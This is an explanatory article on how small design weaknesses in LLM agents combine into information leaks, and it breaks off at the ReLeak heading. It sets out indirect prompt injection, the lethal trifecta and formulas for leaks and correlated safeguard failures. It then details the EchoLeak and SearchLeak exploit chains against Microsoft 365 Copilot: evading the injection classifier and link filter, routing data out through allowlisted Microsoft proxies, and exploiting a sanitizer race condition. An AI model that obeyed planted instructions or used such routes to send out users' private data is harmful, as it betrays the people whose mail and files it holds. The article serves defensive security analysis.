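# How minor design weaknesses in LLM agents combine into serious information leaks

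## What is an LLM agent, and what counts as a leak from one?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. The model only produces text, by computing a plausible continuation of the text it is given. The tools are ordinary functions that connect the model to other systems, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a web fetch. Conventional software passes text to the model, runs the functions it picks and shows the result to a person. The operator is the company or developer who sets up the agent, and the user is the person who types requests. An agent that can read private mail can also pass it to the wrong person, though this often requires several small design flaws in combination.

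Agents of this kind are now common office software. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, had passed 30 million paid licences by July 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento*. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that daily use of Copilot had grown more than fivefold in a year by October, though Microsoft gave no new count of users. Home users now have such agents too. Meta's assistant Muse, launched in September, can connect to and control a person's email and calendar, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that "dots", assistants that work across a user's apps, were now open to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and on by default for Enterprise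 customers.

None of these figures measures how many mailboxes are connected to agents, and a paid licence may go unused. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people that put the share of US adults who use agentic AI at only 8%, which would still be over 20 million people. A fair guess, though only a guess, is that tens of millions of people worldwide have an agent that can read their mail or files.

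### One request, from question to screen

Suppose an office worker asks such an agent to summarise this week's mail. Before sending the request to the model, the software puts the system prompt in front of it. The system prompt is the operator's instructions, which the user normally never sees.

The software then collects information that might help. Microsoft calls this step grounding in its training material for Copilot. Copilot finds relevant content, adds it to the user's request and sends both to the model. It reads only what that user already has permission to open, but for most employees that is a great deal. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats and meetings, along with web pages and anything the user attaches.

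Some requests also need a tool. Zenity Labs, a security research group, has described how Copilot handles them. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, first decides whether the request needs a tool and lists candidates. The model picks a tool, the exact function to run and its inputs, based on the candidates' descriptions and everything the software has gathered so far. The function runs and returns its result to the orchestrator. The model then receives that result along with all the earlier material and writes its reply. For the mail summary, the function would be a mailbox search limited to this week's dates, and the result would be the text of the messages. A harder task can repeat this process many times, and the accumulated text grows each time.

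A model's context is all the text it can read at one moment. In this example, many people wrote it. The operator wrote the system prompt, the user wrote one line, and a developer wrote the tool descriptions. Everyone who emailed the user this week, including strangers and newsletter writers, wrote the rest.

After the model produces a reply, Copilot runs security, compliance and privacy checks on it and passes it to the app for display. Displaying the reply can also send data. A reply is usually text with formatting marks, which the browser or mail program turns into headings, links and pictures. If a picture is on another server, the browser has to request it from that server, and browsers commonly do so without waiting for a click. An outward channel is any way for data to leave the system. The picture request is one, and so are the reply itself, a fetched link and a tool call.

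### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every possible next one:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The program picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. Everything to the right of the bar is the context, a single sequence with no separate slot for commands. Software inserts markers to show where the system prompt ends and where an email starts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, and as with any other token, how strongly they influence the prediction depends on what the model learned in training.

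David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. This missing boundary makes prompt injection possible. The term covers any text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in a document, an email or a web page for the model to read, and so needs no access to the agent.

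In David C's example of the indirect kind, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction even though the recruiter meant the CV only as material to judge.

The markers don't always work in practice. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) planted instructions in web pages and asked a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3 to summarise the pages. One established style of planted text worked in 4 of 136 attempts, while a style the researchers devised worked in 121 of 168. They knew beforehand how the user's request would be worded, which a real attacker often would not, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The gap between the two results matters more than either number, because a test with only the older style would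 have found that the chatbot resisted 97% of the time, even though a change of wording made it fail in most attempts.

Older systems have had versions of this problem. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the industry fixed this in the 1980s with a new standard that moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters on a web page runs as a database command.

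Opinions differ on whether these precedents help. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 studies, treats prompt injection as a modern form of the older injection attacks, because in each of them a system handles data as a command. David C agrees that the attacks are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can write queries in a form that guarantees the engine will never run a visitor's text. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate handling of commands and data on which to base such a guarantee.

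These two views are compatible, because the cause is the same but the fix does not carry over. Even official terminology can blur this distinction. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws that the non-profit MITRE maintains, lists prompt injection as "improper neutralization" of input, which suggests that proper neutralisation is possible. If David C is right, it is not possible for current models, and designers can only make attacks less likely and limit what they achieve.

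The second task is the harder one in an agent. A successful injection makes a plain chatbot give a strange answer, but it may make an agent search a mailbox or fetch a page. David C advises designers to plan as if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

### What counts as a leak

An information leak is data reaching someone who was not entitled to it. MITRE's catalogue has a nearly identical entry, the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised actor, which Singh and colleagues use for both language models and older web software.

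Whether an agent has leaked data depends on who receives it. An agent may summarise a confidential salary letter for the employee concerned, but if the same summary reaches a stranger, it is a leak. Checking permissions when the agent reads a file is therefore not enough to prevent leaks. Copilot's rule of opening only what the user may open is sound, and it should stop an employee from using Copilot to read the director's files, but it does not control where the text goes afterwards.

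A leak does not require an injection, either. Singh and colleagues imagine an online shop whose assistant summarises customers' orders and support tickets. The shop's software gives the assistant more than the customer's screen displays, including session identifiers (the codes by which a website recognises a logged-in visitor) and internal customer numbers. The assistant may reveal these to a customer who asks about the technical details of an order. The mistake came before the model answered, when somebody gave the assistant data it did not need. A prompt injection can also happen without a leak, as when the candidate with the doctored CV carries one out but learns nothing secret from it.

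What can leak is, broadly, whatever the context holds or the tools can fetch:

- instructions, meaning the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools
- credentials, such as passwords, access keys and session identifiers
- documents, including mail, files, chats, unpublished research and the notes that some assistants keep about their users
- other people's records, for instance the orders or medical details of customers who have no part in the conversation.

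These leaks differ a lot in how much harm they do. A leaked instruction may harm nobody by itself, while a leaked key can be worse than any single leaked document because it keeps giving access until someone revokes it.

Models can also repeat fragments of their training data. Singh and colleagues count this as disclosure, and it fits the definition. But the remedies are mostly changes to how developers clean that data and train the model. An agent's designer has more control over the data in the context and the data the tools can access.

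### Two attackers

Two situations keep recurring, and they differ in where the attacker stands.

In one, the attacker is a user of a public assistant, such as a shop's or bank's support chatbot, and wants the operator's secrets, such as the system prompt, a key, or other customers' records. The attacker types to the agent, so any injection is direct. They see every reply and error message, and can reword a failed request as often as the operator allows. They don't need a separate channel to get the data out, because the agent's replies already go to them.

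In the other, the attacker is an outsider who wants a user's private data and can only send a message. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this attacker in a study of a Copilot flaw that the company Aim Security made public in June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired it. (Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it.) The attacker has no account in the victim's organisation and cannot put a question to Copilot, but can email an employee. Like the office worker in the example above, the employee has Copilot switched on, with access to their mail and files, and occasionally asks it for something like a summary of recent messages. Yang and colleagues study a similar attacker, who controls a web page instead of an email.

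Unlike the public user, the outsider must wait for the victim to make a request that brings the outsider's text into the context, and never sees the reply. The data therefore has to leave through another channel, to somewhere the outsider can read it.

The same flaw can therefore be trivial when one attacker uses it and serious when the other does. An image that loads automatically gives the public user little, because the reply is already on their screen, but it may be the outsider's only way to get data out. A detailed error message is more useful to the public user, who can read it, than to the outsider, who never sees the victim's screen. Because Copilot and its competitors are commercial products, the outsider can partly make up for this by buying a licence and studying the replies and error messages in their own account before writing the email.

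## How can several minor weaknesses add up to a serious leak?

The harm a design flaw does depends on the attacker and on the system's other flaws. A mailbox tool that can read too much does no damage as long as only the mailbox's owner controls the agent and sees its answers. A flaw like this, which may do little harm alone, is a weakness. Reviewers often rate weaknesses one at a time, and ten weaknesses rated "low" can look reassuring. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Singhal and Ou (2011) warned that counting a network's vulnerabilities doesn't show how secure it is, because attackers combine them.

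### Chains and composites

*Chains and Composites*, from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), defines a chain as a sequence of two or more separate weaknesses in which one directly creates the conditions for the next. MITRE calls the earlier weakness "primary" and the later one "resultant". In its example, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large to store and becomes a much smaller number. The program then sets aside too little memory and writes past the end of it.

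A composite is a set of weaknesses that create a vulnerability only when all of them are present at once. One example involves symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An attacker can use such a link to redirect a program to the wrong file, but only if the file's name is predictable, the permissions are too loose and the timing leaves a gap. A developer can stop the attack by removing any one of these conditions. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* makes the slightly weaker claim that removing one part "eliminates or sharply reduces the risk". The weaker claim fits language models better, because many of the available repairs only make a failure less likely.

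MITRE also points out that two automatic code scanners can report different ends of the same chain and both be right. Agent reviewers could easily do the same. One team might report that the system prompt is recoverable and another that a database permission is broad, without anyone reporting the combination.

Writers on agents use "chain" more loosely, for any set of weaknesses that together give an outsider information that none gives alone. For instance, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each flaw seemed manageable, but all three were necessary, so the chain is also a composite by MITRE's definitions.

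In an agent, some of the parts that combine into a leak may not be mistakes. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, describes "compositional attacks", which spread a harmful effect over several operations that can each be legitimate, such as reading a file and forwarding a message. Whether the combination crosses a protected boundary depends on the order of the operations, their inputs and who authorised them. A reviewer who looks only for bugs could therefore approve every part and still miss the leak.

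### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison has a short test for such combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that are dangerous together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

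Users want all three capabilities. An assistant that summarises mail has to read private mail, and some of that mail comes from strangers. If the assistant can also send a reply or display a picture from another server, it has all three. Willison listed 17 products affected since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data leaked.

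People can also assemble the trifecta themselves without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages users to mix tools from different makers. One tool may read private files while another fetches web pages, and neither maker knows what else the user has connected. The makers of the individual tools can't block dangerous combinations, but the company whose program runs the tools could still refuse some of them, so Willison seems to go a little too far when he says he thinks vendors can do nothing to protect a user at that point.

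### A leak as a formula

The trifecta can be written as a logical formula, with the outward channels listed separately:

Leak = U and R and (E1 or E2 or E3)

U means untrusted text reaches the model. R means the agent can read private records. Each E is an open outward channel that ends somewhere the attacker can read. E1 might be an image that loads from another server, E2 a web page the agent fetches, and E3 an email it sends. Three channels is only an example, and Willison calls the ways a tool could pass data out "almost limitless".

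Multiplying out the brackets gives three separate paths:

(U and R and E1) or (U and R and E2) or (U and R and E3)

Safety engineers call each of these a minimal cut set, a set of conditions that is just enough to cause the failure. U and R are in all three sets, so removing either stops every path. E1 is in only one, so if a vendor closes it, the agent can still leak through E2 or E3. If the vendor also closes E2, E3 remains.

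*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar formula for a different danger, a model that has learned to behave maliciously when a trigger appears. In this formula, a leak requires all of five conditions: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a permitted way out, and an adversary who can receive or decode the result. Breaking any one of them prevents the leak. However, the paper's list of possible ways out runs from email and search queries to data hidden in ordinary-looking text, and a designer has to close all of them to break that condition.

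The formula also changes with the attacker. A user of a shop's public assistant makes U true by typing, and the shop can't close the reply channel without switching the assistant off. R is therefore the only condition the shop can control. Checking replies can lower the risk from this attacker, but only limiting what the agent can read fully prevents the leak.

Removing U would work equally well against an outsider who can only send a message, but it is hard to do. A mail assistant that never reads mail from strangers isn't much use, and filtering that mail does not make U false. David C's article for the NCSC compares the model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A filter that catches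 95% of planted instructions therefore leaves U true for the other 5%. U is false only if all untrusted text stays out of the context, at least while the agent has access to the private records.

This difficulty helps explain why vendors mostly work on the outward channels. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison calls outward communication by far the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making the product much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests but does not try to keep planted instructions away from the model. Fixed rules enforce the limits, so a planted instruction cannot change them by persuading the model.

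However, a designer who restricts this capability has to find every channel. Anthropic built a page-fetching tool for its Claude chatbot that would open only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The original rule worked as intended for the addresses it covered, but the researcher Ayush Paul used the exception to extract a user's name, employer and home city, as Willison reported in July 2026. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

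### Weaknesses that enable and weaknesses that inform

A weakness is enabling if a given leak cannot happen without it. A lookup tool with too much access is enabling because it supplies R. An unguarded outward channel is enabling for any leak that goes through it.

An informing weakness only reveals to an outsider how the system works. A recoverable system prompt is usually an informing weakness, as is an error message that names internal components. Neither is in the formula, so if the operator fixes only these, every path to the leak stays open.

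They still matter, because they affect how much work the attacker has to do. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, showed how to calculate this. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it as branches. At an AND node the attacker has to complete every branch, so the cost is the sum of the branches. At an OR node any branch will do, so the cost is that of the cheapest. Applied to the leak formula, this gives

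Effort = u + r + min(e1, e2, e3)

where each small letter is the work needed to exploit that condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting text to the model takes an attacker 5 hours, getting at the records takes 40, and the three channels take 10, 15 and 30. The total is 5 + 40 + 10 = 55 hours. Most of the 40 hours goes on guesswork, because the attacker doesn't know what tools the agent has or what they return. If the system prompt lists the tools and the attacker recovers it, the 40 hours might fall to 4 and the total to 19. The leak was possible all along, but it now takes about a third of the work.

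Closing one channel can help very little. In the same sum, an attacker who loses the 10-hour channel uses the 15-hour one, and the total rises only from 19 to 24 hours. Schneier gives a similar example of a safe, where the cheapest attack is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better raises the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, since the thief can presumably hire thugs instead.

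The extra effort an attacker needs protects some products more than others. It may deter a casual attacker who wants one small clinic's records. It protects an assistant with millions of users much less, because one person can do the exploratory work once and then reuse or publish the result.

An informing weakness becomes enabling when the exposed text is itself valuable. The clearest case is a system prompt that contains a credential. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a security non-profit's list of the main risks in LLM applications, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. If a developer does put a database password there, the formula gains a second branch:

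Leak = (U and R and (E1 or E2 or E3)) or (P and K)

P means that an outsider can recover the prompt, and K means that the prompt contains a credential the outsider can use. Narrowing the agent's tools doesn't block this branch, because someone with the password can access the database directly. MITRE lists such a chain, in which reliance on secrecy leads to a password written into the program. A developer who believes that nobody will read a text has less reason to keep passwords out of it.

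Error messages can also leak private data directly if they quote the record that caused the error instead of just naming a component. According to the internet security company Akamai, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list broadened its entry on system prompts into "Hidden Context Exposure". The broader name seems right, since the harm depends on what the hidden text contains, whichever part of the context it came from.

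### An invented example: the clinic's booking assistant

Suppose a clinic puts a booking assistant on its website. Patients log in and message it to make, move or cancel appointments. The assistant has one tool that looks up appointments and another that emails confirmations. A security review finds four weaknesses and rates each as low severity.

The first weakness is that a patient can get the assistant to reveal its system prompt. The prompt names the two tools and includes a rule that the assistant should look up only the patient it is talking to. It contains no password, and the reviewer sees nothing secret in it.

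The second weakness is an error message that appears when a lookup fails. It shows the patient the names of the fields in an appointment record, including one for the reason for the visit. Field names are not patient data, so this also seems minor.

The third weakness is that the lookup tool can read every patient's appointments. The reviewer rates this low because the system prompt has an instruction to fetch only the current patient's appointments, and the assistant followed it in every test.

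The fourth weakness is a gap in the output check, which tests what the model produces before anyone sees it. The clinic's check scans the assistant's on-screen replies for other patients' details, but not the confirmation emails. These emails contain only what the assistant has looked up, which should be the patient's own booking.

The attacker here is someone with a patient account who wants to know about another patient. Anyone with an account can type to the assistant, so U is true from the start. There are two outward channels, the reply (E1) and the confirmation email (E2):

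Leak = U and R and (E1 or E2)

The lookup tool supplies R, and the gap in the output check leaves E2 open. The attacker still has to get the model to break the rule in its prompt, but models sometimes fail to follow such rules. The prompt and the error notice save the attacker time by revealing that a lookup tool exists, that only a written rule limits it, and that the records include the reason for each visit. Together, these four weaknesses, each rated low, could let one patient find out why a neighbour is seeing a doctor.

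| Weakness | What it contributes | What its repair removes |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable system prompt | The names of the tools and the rule that limits them | Some of the attacker's head start, but no path |
| Detailed error notice | The names of the fields in an appointment record | Some guesswork, but no path |
| Lookup tool that reads every patient's appointments | R, access to other people's records | Every path |
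| Output check that ignores emails | E2, an unchecked way out | The unchecked email path, though replies and emails can still leak whatever the check misses |

The reviewer had a reason for each low rating. They rated the lookup tool low because they trusted the prompt's rule, and the gap in the output check low because they trusted the tool to fetch only the patient's own booking. But each rating depended on another part of the system working, and that part was on the same list of weaknesses.

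The clinic should repair the lookup tool first. The surrounding software already has the logged-in patient's identity and can pass it to the tool without involving the model. The tool then returns only that patient's appointments, whatever input the model gives it. This works only if the login is secure. If anyone could log in as a patient with just a name and date of birth, the tool would show them that patient's appointments, and R would still be true.

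The other three repairs are still worth making. A plain error notice takes almost no work to add, and a check on the emails would help if someone later gave the assistant a new tool with broad access. But if the clinic made only those three, the leak could still happen whenever the output check missed something. If the system prompt had contained a usable database password, repairing the lookup tool alone would not have been enough.

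### What several safeguards are worth together

Each condition in the formula is either true or false, but most safeguards around a language model work only some of the time, so designers add more of them, an approach called defence in depth. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that current defences "rarely compose", meaning that combining defences that each work does not necessarily guarantee the security of the whole system.

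The usual argument for layering safeguards is that an attacker's chances of getting past each one multiply. Singhal and Ou apply this to an attacker who has to break into a web server and then into the database behind it. They give the first step a 0.2 chance of success, and the second a 0.6 chance once the first has worked, so the whole attack has a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of success. This multiplication is valid because the second figure assumes that the first step has succeeded. People who multiply the failure rates of safeguards usually measure each safeguard separately, so they have to assume that the failures are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

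Take four independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative and do not describe any real product. The share that gets past all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 100 attempts this comes to about 1%, and for 10,000 attempts to about 63%. Someone with a script could make 10,000 attempts on a public assistant that sets no limit, and an outsider could send one email to each of 10,000 employees. A cap on attempts is therefore a valuable safeguard in its own right. Willison argues that in application security even 99% is a failing grade, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% until they find it.

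Now suppose that in 5% of attempts some shared cause defeats all four safeguards at once. The rate per attempt becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 500 times higher. The attacker now has a better than even chance after 14 attempts, where independent safeguards would have required nearly 7,000. A fifth safeguard would cut the independent rate to 1 in 100,000, but if the same cause defeats it too, the actual rate stays at 5%.

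Testing the safeguards one by one would not reveal the problem. Each of the four could still stop 90% of attempts, but if half of its failures came from the shared cause, all four would again fail together about 5% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme case. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

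In an agent, the most likely shared cause is probably the language model. A designer may count the rule in the system prompt, the model's training to refuse and a second copy of the model that checks the output as three layers. But wording that misleads the model once may mislead it all three times. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write, defend and test software, describes independence as something defence in depth relies on. If the same model writes, defends and tests the software, all three stages share its blind spots.

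*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run miss the same actions. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If they had failed independently, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The text patterns missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if the two had failed independently.

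Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of cases that all the safeguards miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. By this measure, the two judges counted as about 1.3 layers, and the patterns with one judge as about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Improving one safeguard's score did not always improve the combination. An extra set of patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges would already have caught all the additional actions it caught.

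These results favour combining safeguards that work in different ways, but the sample was too small to prove that patterns and judges are independent. On another team's test set, the pairs of patterns and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Independent safeguards can also be weak. The standard patterns missed 53% of a set of cloud-related actions, which they did not target. The study also included no attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

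Defences may also fail together for a reason other than a common design. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The defences did not fail independently, but much of the overlap disappeared once the analysis allowed for how easily the unprotected model could be made to produce each harmful behaviour, since some attacks were hard for every defence to stop. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks got past the full set than the separate measurements had predicted. The full set also refused 83% of harmless requests, against a predicted 60%. A designer who keeps adding layers may therefore get less protection than expected and a less useful product.

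Even a very good test of the complete system can miss rare failures. Willison reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in one mode of its coding agent. If the true success rate were 1 in 240, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of recording no successes, and 10,000 attempts would produce around 40 successes.

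## What went wrong in the Microsoft 365 Copilot cases?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three sets of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Each would have let someone with no account at the victim's company steal private mail or files through Copilot. Microsoft fixed them all before publication, and no real attack using any of them is known. Because all three affected the same product, the cases also show how well its defences worked as Microsoft fixed old flaws and added features.

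In all of the attacks, Copilot followed its rule of opening only what the employee may open. The rule didn't stop them because Copilot used the employee's access on the outsider's behalf.

### EchoLeak: one email and three failed safeguards

According to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The team published its findings on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. It scores 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale that accounts for factors such as how much the victim has to do.

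The attacker emailed an employee, who later asked Copilot an ordinary work question that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use, not that criminals used it.

Aim Labs' account, now on the website of Cato Networks (2025), explains how the email got into the context. In the grounding step, Copilot uses a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to collect material that might help with a question. It selects text by relevance, and an outsider can make an email relevant by writing about something staff often ask about. The relevance score doesn't measure whether the sender is trustworthy.

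Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, which it calls cross-prompt injection attempts, or XPIA. The classifier could work only if such instructions looked different from ordinary mail, but office mail is full of requests to look up figures, send files and leave things out of summaries. Aim Labs worded its email as a message to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. Microsoft can partly fix this by training a classifier on wording that has got past it, but the next attacker can choose different wording.

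Copilot also had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its replies, because a web address can contain data, and whoever runs the website receives the whole address when a browser requests it. The filter's designers assumed that it would recognise every way of writing a link, but it missed a less common form in Markdown, the notation that Copilot uses to format replies. The display software still turned that form into a working link. The filter also missed the equivalent form for pictures, which was worse because a browser loads a picture without waiting for a click. A more reliable filter would check the links and pictures that the display software is about to use, so that the two programs couldn't interpret the same text differently.

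The browser also enforced a content security policy, an allowlist supplied by the web page. Under this policy, the browser could load pictures and other material only from sites on the list. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but Microsoft's own services were, including a Microsoft Teams proxy, a program that fetches material from other sites on request. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

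The browser followed the list throughout. The mistake was assuming that a request to a Microsoft address would end at Microsoft. A designer can correct this by removing the proxy from the list or by restricting where the proxy can send requests. Microsoft made its actual fixes on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything but also could not inspect the fixes.

Aim Labs blamed "design flaws typical of RAG Copilots". That seems right for how the email got in, because any assistant that retrieves text from strangers has the same problem. It explains less well how the data got out, because a rival product with the same retrieval flaw could lack an equivalent of the Teams proxy, and this particular chain would then fail.

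### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim Labs also introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text from outside an organisation makes a model use private data from inside it without the user asking. The term is more useful as a name for the boundary that failed than as a name for a new exploitation technique, which is how Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* presents it.

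Not every prompt injection crosses this boundary; the job applicant's doctored CV doesn't make the model touch anyone's private records. But in EchoLeak, a stranger's email determined what Copilot did with the employee's documents. Aim Labs saw this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that each component gets only the access its current task needs. An outside sender has no right to read internal files, so their email shouldn't be able to direct a program that can read them.

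A reviewer can use the idea to test whether outside text can change what happens to inside data, but it is harder to turn into a rule that software can enforce. Suppose a client emails a question about an invoice, and the employee asks Copilot to answer it from the company's accounts. The client's text then directs a search of private records, which is legitimate because the employee asked for it. A rule that kept outside text away from inside data would block this request too. To distinguish the request from EchoLeak, the software has to identify what the employee wanted, but a language model keeps no separate record of which text expressed that.

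### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

A year after EchoLeak became public, Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of another security company, described SearchLeak. It affected Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. Microsoft assigned it CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and had fixed it by the time the details appeared in mid-June.

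This attacker needed the employee to click a link. Staff training and mail filters are meant to prevent clicks on dangerous links, but both depend heavily on where a link leads. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) pointed out that this link led to the real microsoft.com, so the usual filters were unlikely to flag it. Those filters check who owns the site, and the danger was in the rest of the address.

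The link contained text that Copilot treated as the employee's own request. Search engines have accepted links like this for decades so that people can share searches. An ordinary search engine only matches words, so a strange query can at worst return irrelevant results. A language model can follow the query as an instruction, so the link became a way to instruct an agent with access to a mailbox.

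The attacker wrote the text, but the victim's click submitted it as though the victim had typed it, so this was neither a typical direct injection nor a typical indirect one. A classifier that looks for planted instructions in retrieved mail would presumably have found nothing, because the instructions weren't there. One fix is to put the text from the link in the search box and wait for the user to submit it. That still relies on the user to read the text, but clicking the link no longer submits it.

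Copilot had a cleaner to make its replies safe to display. Replies can contain HTML, the code of web pages, which a browser acts on, for instance by loading a picture. The cleaner removed the dangerous code, but only after the browser had begun to display the reply. Chatbots usually show text while the model is still producing it, and a browser can request a picture almost instantly. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The designers had assumed that cleaning would always come before display. To guarantee that order, the software has to hold back each piece of the reply until the cleaner has finished with it.

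The picture request still had to get past the browser's allowlist. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the list and would fetch pictures from other sites on request. The browser asked Bing for the picture, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them. The allowlist relied on the same assumption that had failed in EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams.

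Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) describes SearchLeak as a prompt injection combined with "two classic web flaws". Web developers knew how to prevent both flaws long before language models existed. A team that tested only the model's resistance to planted instructions would have missed the web flaws, while one that tested only the website might have considered a search link containing words harmless.

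The data that could leak included emails, meeting details, stored files and the one-time codes that websites email to confirm a login. A thief who already had the password to another of the victim's accounts could use such a code to get into it before the code expired.

### Was every link necessary?

Taler, who wrote Varonis's account, argues that each of the three flaws enabled the next and that the attack needed them all. The leak formula makes the argument easy to check once the outward channel is split into its two parts:

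Leak = U and R and D and F

Here the link supplies U, and Copilot's access to company records supplies R. D is the browser loading an image in the reply before the sanitizer removes it, and F is an allowlisted service forwarding the request to the attacker.

Taler is right that fixing any one of the three weaknesses would have broken this chain. Without U, the attacker cannot tell Copilot what to look for. Without D, Copilot may find the data and put it into an image URL, but the browser never requests that URL. Without F, the allowlist blocks the browser's direct request to the attacker's server.

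The formula's fourth condition, R, is Copilot's access to the company's records. Varonis's list leaves it out because it isn't a flaw. Copilot Enterprise Search is meant to read those records. R is the only one of the four conditions that a customer can do much about. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) advised security teams to limit which data stores the AI can access. This would not have prevented the attack, but it would have reduced the data an attacker could steal.

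Fixing a weakness that one chain depends on also may not prevent other leaks. If Microsoft had repaired only the search link, the faulty timing and the picture service would both have remained. An attacker could have used them after finding another way to get text to the model, such as the email that EchoLeak had already used.

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. The scores differ because only Microsoft counted the victim's click as an obstacle. In August 2026 Varonis described another chain, CoSnitch, in the consumer version of Copilot, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported.

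### ReLeak: one way in and three ways out

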